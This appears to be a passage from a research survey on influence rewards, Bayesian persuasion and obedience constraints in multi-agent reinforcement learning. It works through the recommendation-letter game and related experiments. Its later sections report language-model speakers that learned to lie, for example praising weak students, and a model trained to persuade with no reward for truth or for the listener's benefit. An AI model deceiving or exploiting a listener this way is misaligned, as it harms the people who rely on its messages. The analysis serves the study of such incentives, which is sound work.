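Value estimates are least reliable early in training, when the agents most need guidance. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore rewards influence at first and gradually shifts to rewarding value as the estimates improve. In its tests against opponents that the team had not trained with, the team won 40.2% of games with a bonus based only on influence, 37.1% with one based only on value, and 49.6% with a steady shift from the first to the second.

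But the paper measures value by how sensitive the team's expected return is to each feature of the game, ignoring the direction of the change. A feature that would sharply lower the return counts as much as one that would sharply raise it. In the two-door game, the listener's choice gets the same weight whether the speaker is leading the listener to the prize or away from it. This weighting alone could not separate honest speakers from liars, so the team's shared task reward has to do that.

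Methods that predict the future can also go wrong when their predictions are inaccurate. Yu and colleagues' program won 88.8% of games across three maps when it looked three steps ahead. At ten steps, its predictions were too poor to distinguish actions with large effects from actions with small ones, and it won 68.2%, less than the plain learner.

Curiosity causes a subtler problem, because EDTI counts a listener's curiosity bonus as part of its value. Suppose that in the lopsided game a listener also earns 10 divided by the square root of the number of times it has opened a door, the form of bonus the paper uses. After 100 rounds with a truthful speaker, it has opened the left door about 90 times and the right door about 10 times, so the bonus is now 1.05 for the left door and 3.16 for the right. When the prize is on the left, sending the listener there is worth 2.05 points, including the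 bonus, and sending it to the empty room is worth 3.16, so the speaker gains by lying. After 1,000 rounds the bonuses have shrunk to 0.33 and 1.00, and the speaker again does better by telling the truth.

This is deliberate in a maze, where the goal is to get teammates to places they have not tried. It also explains why EDTI's reward was noisy early in the four-room maze and became clear only as the curiosity bonus faded. Where a wrong turn does serious damage, the speaker's exploration would harm the listener.

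### Rewarding in kind

The designs so far mostly suit teams. Selfish agents have less reason to care about a listener's value, so Zhou and colleagues use the change in that value to give them a reason. They adapt EDTI's comparison to single actions. An action's value influence is the other agent's expected return after that action, minus the average of that return over the actions the influencer might have taken in the same situation.

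Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance with each other agent:

B(t) = B(t−1) + (other's influence on me) − (my influence on the other).

The extra reward for an action is the existing balance multiplied by the action's influence on the other agent. The balance is positive if the other agent has been helpful, so helping it earns reward, and negative if it has been harmful, so harming it earns reward. Suppose a speaker that has been choosing its words by coin toss has a balance of −0.4 with its listener. Naming the right door would have a value influence of +0.4 and earn −0.16, and naming the wrong door would earn +0.16. An agent can therefore earn this reward by lowering another agent's value as punishment. Subtracting its own influence from the balance keeps the agent from punishing forever.

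In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.98 points. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator instead, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03. The Reciprocator lost only slightly to a much better-informed method that could practise against thousands of copies of its opponent, averaging −1.06 to that method's −0.98. In a grid game, a player who takes one of the other player's coins gains one point and the other player loses two. A pair of Reciprocators soon learned to collect their own coins in this game, averaging about 8 points every 32 steps, compared with about 2 for an earlier method that had to model its opponent.

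The comparison misses a kind of influence that EDTI's detects. Like the model-of-others version of the influence reward, it holds the influencer's own view fixed, so a speaker that always tells the truth or always lies scores zero. Zhou and colleagues observed a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. As the ordinary learner became predictable, its measured influence shrank towards zero and the Reciprocator started to exploit the learner. That exploitation made the extra reward active again and restored cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

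An opponent can also try to shift the baseline. If a speaker lies for so long that its listener expects to win only 10% of the time, tossing a coin seems to help the listener by +0.4 per round. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by learning the baseline from many past episodes instead of only the latest. The speaker then has to lie for longer before its lies stop counting against it, but a patient speaker could still do this.

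### Guessing what another agent gains

Agents might also be able to estimate each other's rewards without seeing them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies that model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. This requires access to the others' observations and actions during training, but not to their rewards or value functions. The paper uses the estimates to reward fairness or generosity rather than influence, but a speaker could use them to judge how much its listener gained.

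The estimates were good enough to produce cooperation in all three of the paper's games. In one, some agents must lose points to pull a lever before others can leave a room. With five agents, two of the self-referenced versions reached the best possible total of 17 points. Ordinary learners never came close, because pulling the lever helps only other agents. In Cleanup, agents using the estimates collected about as many apples as agents that saw the true rewards. They did worse in Harvest, where the penalty for being hit by a beam was so large that it dominated what the reward model learned.

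The Cleanup results also show a weakness in adding up other agents' gains, as influence rewards do when there are several listeners. Agents rewarded for the others' true average outcome collected the most apples, 1,530 in total, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. When the reward instead used self-referenced estimates and penalised inequality, the agents collected about 12% fewer apples, but all five shared the apples and the work roughly equally.

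Predicting other agents' future rewards was less reliable than estimating their current ones. Some versions added the agent's own value estimate, evaluated from the other agent's position, so that an agent cleaning the river would not look badly off just before the apples grew back. This helped when agents could see the whole map. When they could see only their surroundings, it destroyed cooperation among agents that cared about inequality, including those given the true rewards.

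The method's main assumption is that agents want the same things. The researchers tested this in Cleanup by making an apple worth two points to two of the five agents. The self-referenced agents still shared more evenly than agents with true rewards, but no agent gave more apples to those that valued them more. An influence reward built on such estimates would have the same limit. A speaker that wants the prize would be rewarded for leading any listener to the right door, even one that had no use for the prize and wanted to go elsewhere.

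## Requiring that the listener gain from following a signal

A speaker rewarded for raising its listener's value can leave the listener worse off than if the speaker had said nothing, because the reward compares each announcement only with the speaker's other announcements. A listener-benefit constraint keeps the speaker's reward unchanged but rules out any signal that the listener would do better to disobey. Economists developed the theory of such constraints well before anyone applied them to learning agents.

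### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether someone can change a rational person's decision just by choosing what information that person gets. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets one point for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one, and the prosecutor gets one point for every conviction. Before learning anything about the defendant, the prosecutor chooses an investigation, which sets how likely each finding is if the defendant is guilty and if the defendant is innocent. The judge knows these probabilities, and the prosecutor must report the finding truthfully.

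With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It points to guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge is just willing to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

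Only the prosecutor gains from this investigation. The judge's verdicts are correct for 70% of defendants, the 30% who are guilty and the 40% who are innocent and acquitted. Acquitting everyone would also be correct for 70%.

### The obedience constraint

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the speaker loses nothing by only recommending actions. If several findings would each lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor could replace them with the single message "convict". Convicting was the judge's best choice after each finding, so it is still the best choice when the judge knows only that one of them occurred.

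A recommendation works only if the listener wants to follow it. Let s be the state of the world, P(s) its probability, φ(a | s) the probability that the speaker recommends action a in that state, and u(s, a) the listener's payoff. The obedience constraint is

Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [ u(s, a) − u(s, a′) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states, and the inequality must hold for every recommended action a and every alternative a′. In words, over all the occasions when the speaker recommends a, the listener must do at least as well on average by taking a as by taking any other single action.

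The constraint also protects a listener that always obeys. Adding up the inequalities for all recommendations, with the same alternative a′ each time, shows that always obeying gives at least as much reward as always taking a′. A listener with no other information therefore does at least as well by following the speaker as by ignoring it, even if it never learns which signals are reliable. The free-listener argument, by contrast, relies on the listener learning to ignore bad signals.

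In the lopsided two-door game, the constraint rules out the coin-tossing speaker, because a listener told "right" would win nine times in ten by going left. It also rules out the speaker that always names the wrong door. But in the original game, where the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, the coin-tossing speaker satisfies the constraint. The listener wins half the time whether it obeys or not, so the left-hand side is zero.

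### Recommendation letters

The standard test case for learning agents is a game about recommendation letters. A professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer reads each letter and decides whether to hire the student, but has no other way to tell strong students from weak ones. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for every hire. Without letters, the employer would lose a third of a point per hire on average, so it hires nobody.

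If the professor recommends only the strong students, each side averages 1/3 per student. Suppose instead that the professor also recommends a share w of the weak ones. The obedience constraint for "hire" is

(1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × w × (−1) ≥ 0,

which gives w ≤ 1/2. The professor averages 1/3 + 2w/3 and the employer 1/3 − 2w/3, so the professor does best by recommending half of the weak students. The professor then gets 2/3 and the employer gets nothing. The constraint holds, but with nothing to spare.

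The influence reward is the same for these two schemes. If the employer always obeys, the reward is the average entropy of the letters from the employer's point of view. Honest letters recommend a third of students, and also recommending half of the weak students raises this to two thirds. The entropy is 0.918 bits in both cases. The table adds three more schemes.

| Students recommended | Influence reward | Professor | Employer |
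|---|---|---|---|
| All strong | 0.918 bits | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All strong, a quarter of the weak | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| All strong, half of the weak | 0.918 bits | 2/3 | 0 |
| Three quarters of the strong, three eighths of the weak | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A professor rewarded only for influence would want to recommend exactly half of all students. Under the constraint, the best way to do this for the employer is to recommend every strong student and a quarter of the weak ones, which halves the employer's gain compared with honest letters. The professor could also replace some of the recommended strong students with weak ones until the employer gained nothing, and still earn the same influence reward.

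The result is worse if the formula holds the professor's own view fixed, because honest letters then earn no reward. The best scheme under the constraint recommends two thirds of the strong students and one third of the weak. It earns 0.918 bits and leaves the employer with no gain. So adding the constraint to an influence reward prevents losses, but it doesn't make the influencer informative.

### Putting the constraint into training

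*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) brings the constraint into reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues find it reassuring that listeners heed a speaker only when it benefits them. Lin and colleagues argue that the influence reward lacks an obedience constraint, because it doesn't take into account whether the listener has a reason to listen. They don't test this, since the influence reward is not among the methods they compare.

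Their setting is a Markov signalling game. At each step the speaker sees the whole state and sends a signal. The listener sees only part of the state, reads the signal and acts. The listener's action determines both agents' rewards and the next state. Sending a signal carries no penalty, and the two agents may have different reward functions.

To train the speaker, Lin and colleagues derive a signalling gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the speaker's network:

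W(s, a) × [ ∇ log π(a | o, σ) + ∇ log φ(σ | s, o) ].

W(s, a) is the speaker's expected return when the listener takes action a in state s. σ is the signal, o is the listener's own observation, and π is the listener's policy. An ordinary learner would use only the φ term, which makes signals more likely when good returns follow them. The π term also accounts for how the listener's action would change if the signal changed slightly.

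Lin and colleagues argue that an update without the π term is biased. That claim seems too strong. If the listener's policy stays fixed during the update, the return that follows a signal already reflects the listener's response. The π term may still help by giving the speaker more direct information about that response than trial and error would.

They also change the constraint. With one signal per action, a listener either obeys or ignores the speaker, and a few bad recommendations early in training can end communication for good. They therefore let the speaker send any signal, with no fixed meaning, and require

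Σ d(s) φ(σ | s, o) Σ [ π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′) ] W_L(s, a) ≥ 0

for every pair of signals σ and σ′. The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over the listener's actions. Here d(s) is how often state s comes up, and W_L is the listener's expected return. When the speaker sends σ, the listener's reaction to σ must serve it at least as well as its reaction to σ′ would have. Lin and colleagues prove that the best scheme for the speaker is the same under either form of the constraint.

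The two forms can differ before training gets that far. An employer that hired everyone whatever the letter said would lose a third of a point per student. It would react identically to the two letters, so the extended constraint would equal zero and count as satisfied. The original constraint would fail, because the employer would do better by not hiring.

In training, the constraint is applied as a penalty. When the estimated left-hand side falls below zero, the program pushes the speaker's network to raise it, with a strength the designer sets in advance. In the lopsided two-door game, this would start pushing the speaker back once it said "right" in more than 20% of rounds, even if the listener was still following. The early push is useful because once the listener gives up, the speaker has no reward left to guide it back. But the push is proportional to how differently the listener reacts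 to different signals, so it falls to zero once the listener ignores them all. The penalty can therefore prevent communication from breaking down but can't restart it.

### What the trained agents learned

Lin and colleagues trained agents on the letter game with at least 15 random seeds per method, counted the failed runs, and reported the results as learning curves. Without the constraint, speakers ended up writing letters that the employer ignored, whether or not they used the signalling gradient. With the constraint, speakers reached the scheme that is best for the professor, which in theory gives the professor 2/3 and the employer nothing. An older method, DIAL, passes the listener's learning signal back to the speaker, so its speakers learned to serve the listener and wrote honest letters.

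The employer therefore did better under DIAL than under the constraint. Lin and colleagues judge success mainly by the speaker's reward, and by that standard the constraint worked. In theory, the constraint also didn't lower the two sides' combined payoff, because 2/3 + 0 equals 1/3 + 1/3.

Their other task, Reaching Goals, uses a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 grid. The speaker wants the listener to reach red apples, but the listener wants to reach green ones. Only the listener can move, and it sees only its own position. At each step, both lose points based on how far the listener is from the apple they prefer. Lin and colleagues conclude from the curves that the signalling gradient was essential here. It had made little difference in the letter game, where one student's letter doesn't affect the next. The speaker also earned less when the listener could see more.

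In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) had a simple learning program play the professor in the letter game. The program chose what share of strong and weak students to recommend, and the employer was told these shares. In 100 trials of 200,000 interactions, the professor mostly settled on recommending every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. Shares could change only in steps of 5%, and 45% was the highest share of weak students that left the employer strictly better off hiring the students recommended. The professor's average reward was 0.54 and the employer's was 0.06.

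The professor's other common scheme was to recommend no strong students and 55% of the weak ones. This is the same scheme with the two signals swapped, so a missing recommendation counts in a student's favour. Lin and colleagues also found that the meaning of the signals varied with the random seed, and that the employer always learned to interpret them.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play the letter game, a game about police patrols and a version of the prosecutor game. They optimised the prompts instead of retraining the models, and used the obedience constraint as a penalty. Removing the penalty markedly changed how often the speaker lied, for example by praising a weak student, but hardly changed how often it praised a strong one. Removing the step that told the listener about the speaker's scheme had little effect on either rate.

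### A margin for the listener

An employer that gains exactly nothing has little reason to keep reading letters. Lin and colleagues suggest requiring the constraints to hold by a margin ε greater than zero. If the margin applies to the recommendation to hire, the letter game requires

1/3 − 2w/3 ≥ ε, or w ≤ (1 − 3ε)/2.

If the professor recommends as many students as this allows, the employer gains exactly ε per student and the professor gets 2/3 − ε. With a margin of 0.1, for example, the professor can recommend 35% of the weak students. With a margin of 1/3, the professor must be completely honest, and no scheme can meet a larger margin.

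A margin has less effect on a professor who earns only influence reward. With a margin ε of up to 1/6, the professor can still use a scheme worth one bit, and the employer gets between ε and 1/6. With a margin above 1/6, the professor earns less than one bit and the employer gets exactly ε. In the original two-door game, any positive margin would rule out the coin.

A margin also protects against the listener's mistaken beliefs. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) notes that with a margin of ε, the listener still does best to follow the signal when its starting beliefs are off by about ε, and that the margin lowers the speaker's expected reward by an amount of the same order. Suppose the employer believes that 30% of students are strong, when in fact a third are. If the professor recommends half of the weak students, the employer expects 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 from following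 the letters and stops hiring. If the professor recommends 40% of them, the employer expects 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02 and keeps hiring.

In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a larger margin made the speaker more honest, measured as the difference between how often it sent the same signal for strong and for weak students. Honesty stopped rising at a margin of about 0.15. That figure doesn't fit the formula above, partly because they applied the margin to the sum of all the constraints. With a fully obedient employer, that sum is 1 − 4w/3, which is already 1/3 when w is one half, so a margin of 0.15 should have had no effect. The margin may have had an effect because employers were only partly obedient during training. The sum is proportional to how differently the employer treats the two letters, so the margin would have mattered most while the employer was still unsure whether to trust them.

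### Gain compared with what

The obedience constraint compares following a signal with the other actions the listener could take in the same situation. This is enough in Kamenica and Gentzkow's setting, where the speaker can only supply information and cannot change the listener's payoffs. It is not enough when the influencer can also act. The influencer that locks one of two doors at random meets the constraint because opening the unlocked door is the listener's best response, even though the lock halves the listener's wins.

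Sreenivas and Larson instead compare the listener's return with what it would earn on its own. This test would catch the locked door, but it does little to protect a listener that does badly alone. They show this in a 10 × 10 grid where the listener wants apples and the speaker may want diamonds. The speaker decides how often to recommend the move that is best for the listener rather than for itself. In some runs it could also take a share of the listener's reward. The table shows the listener's average reward.

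| Listener sees | Alone | Free advice, same goals | Free advice, speaker wants only diamonds | Paid advice, same goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% of the grid | −20.81 | 53.72 | −6.26 | 6.31 |
| About half of the grid | 11.69 | 53.67 | 35.34 | 20.13 |

The listener did better with advice than alone in every column, so the test was met, but the test does not set how much the listener must gain. The short-sighted listener gained much less from a speaker with different goals, though it still gained because almost any advice was better than wandering. When the speaker charged for advice, it took most of the listener's benefit, even when both agents wanted the same apples. With the short-sighted listener, charging raised the speaker's average from 53.72 to 78.49 and lowered the listener's from 53.72 to 6.31.

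The listener's alternative may also be another adviser. *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) studies agents that choose one signal from several sources, and defines obedience as preferring the designer's signal to the others. Suppose the employer could replace the letters with a test that passed every strong student and a quarter of the weak. The test would be worth 1/6 per student to the employer, who would switch to it if the professor recommended more than a quarter of the weak students, so competition from the test would limit the professor as a required margin would.

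A test on total return can also miss bad advice. A professor could write honest letters for nine students and then recommend the tenth without assessing them. An employer who always follows the letters gains an average total of 3 points from the first nine and loses an average of a third of a point on the tenth. The employer is still ahead overall, but would do better to ignore the last letter. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (2026) avoids this by requiring that following the recommendation be best at every time, whatever information the agents might hold.

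### What the speaker has to know and promise

The constraint depends on the listener's payoffs, so whoever enforces it has to know them. Lin and colleagues train an extra network to estimate the listener's returns, and the speaker's updates pass through the listener's policy. They defend this as normal practice in simulated training, where one program holds all the data. Sreenivas and Larson assume that the speaker knows all of the listener's rewards. Value-based rewards have the same drawback of requiring the listener's payoffs.

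A listener may ignore a signal if the sender is wrong about the listener's payoffs. Suppose the professor assumes the employer loses 1 point for each weak hire, but the employer actually loses 2. The professor recommends half of the weak students, but the employer would follow the recommendations only if they included at most a quarter of the weak students, so it hires nobody.

The theory also assumes commitment: the speaker fixes its scheme in advance, describes it honestly and sticks to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is realistic, such as clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before collecting data. Without commitment, the letter game becomes cheap talk. The professor gains by recommending weak students too, so the employer expects everyone to get a recommendation and hires nobody. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that cheap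 talk and persuasion with commitment both appear in multi-agent reinforcement learning, usually without being named, although game theory has already answered some of the questions that researchers test by experiment.

Lin and colleagues argue that repeated interaction can replace commitment, because the listener learns from experience what the signals mean. But in their runs without the constraint, repetition alone was not enough in the letter game. A penalty during training partly serves as a promise, since it stops the speaker from taking every short-term gain. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) has a language model describe its own signalling scheme during the conversation instead of committing to it beforehand. The listener can reason about this description, but unless the listener can check it, it is only another message.

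### Listeners that hold out for more

Obedience constraints assume that the listener takes the better of two options today. An employer that expects to deal with the same professor for years could refuse to hire anyone until the letters became more honest, even though each refusal leaves it worse off or no better off at the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that computing the best scheme for far-sighted listeners is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They suggest the margin as a practical way to make refusing less attractive.

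Language models resisted in this way when Li and colleagues let the same pair play several rounds and remember earlier ones. The speaker was fairly honest at first, then found that lying earned more, then did worse when the listener retaliated. It eventually settled on lying relatively rarely.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, treat persuasion as a negotiation for this reason. A listener can always ignore the speaker, which sets both sides' payoffs to what they would be without communication. In a single round the speaker makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can keep nearly all of the gain. Over many rounds, neither side automatically gets to make the first offer. A common solution for bargaining, due to John Nash, picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In the letter game that product is

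(1/3 + 2w/3)(1/3 − 2w/3) = 1/9 − 4w²/9,

which is largest when w is zero. An employer with equal bargaining power would therefore get completely honest letters, whereas the obedience constraint alone allows letters worth nothing to it.

### Several listeners

With several listeners, the constraint requires that each do best by following its signal if the others follow theirs. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium, so the shared coin in the matching game satisfies it. In the game of Chicken, the "bad" recommendations also satisfy the constraint, even though they leave both players worse off than having no mediator. The "very good" recommendations, which would benefit the players most, violate it.

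A signal may also be worth following only if others follow it. In the matching game, suppose the coin tells both players to choose Y, which the first player likes less. If the second player ignores the coin and chooses at random, the first averages 1.5 points from Y and 4.5 from X, so the first should ignore it too. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, notes that the usual argument for restricting a designer to obedient recommendations assumes that the players settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) uses a stricter rule called sequential obedience, which puts the agents in an order and requires that each do best by following its recommendation even if only the agents before it comply. The shared coin would fail a test this cautious, because the player placed first in the order can't count on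 the other to comply.

Learning methods lag behind this theory. Lin and colleagues described a version of their game with several listeners but did not test it, and they left open how to write the constraints when one listener's payoff depends on what another does.

### Persuasion without the constraint

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) build on the same theory but train a language model only to persuade. The model argues for a claim, and a fixed listener model gives its stance on a seven-point scale. The speaker's reward is how much better the listener's final stance suits the speaker than the stance the listener would have taken at the start. The reward has no term for the listener's benefit or for the truth of the message.

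Cheng and You describe their framework as one for truthful persuasion that improves welfare. In the theory, a rational listener doesn't lose, because it works out what each message is worth and ignores it if necessary. They acknowledge that their listeners fell short of that. Reinforcement learning raised a small Llama speaker's average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points against the listener it trained with, and from 1.34 to 1.67 against a Mistral listener it hadn't trained with. DeepSeek-R1, a strong speaker, moved the Mistral listener by 1.48 points in one round and a Llama listener by 0.23.

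With a listener like that, someone would have to impose the constraint on the speaker, and that requires defining a payoff for the listener. For many of the claims in these debates, nobody can say how many points a person gains by agreeing more strongly. Bargaining is easier, because any deal above the buyer's limit price leaves the buyer worse off. In the negotiations over groceries, an obedience constraint would have ruled out every such deal, though the seller could still have taken the whole gain from trade.
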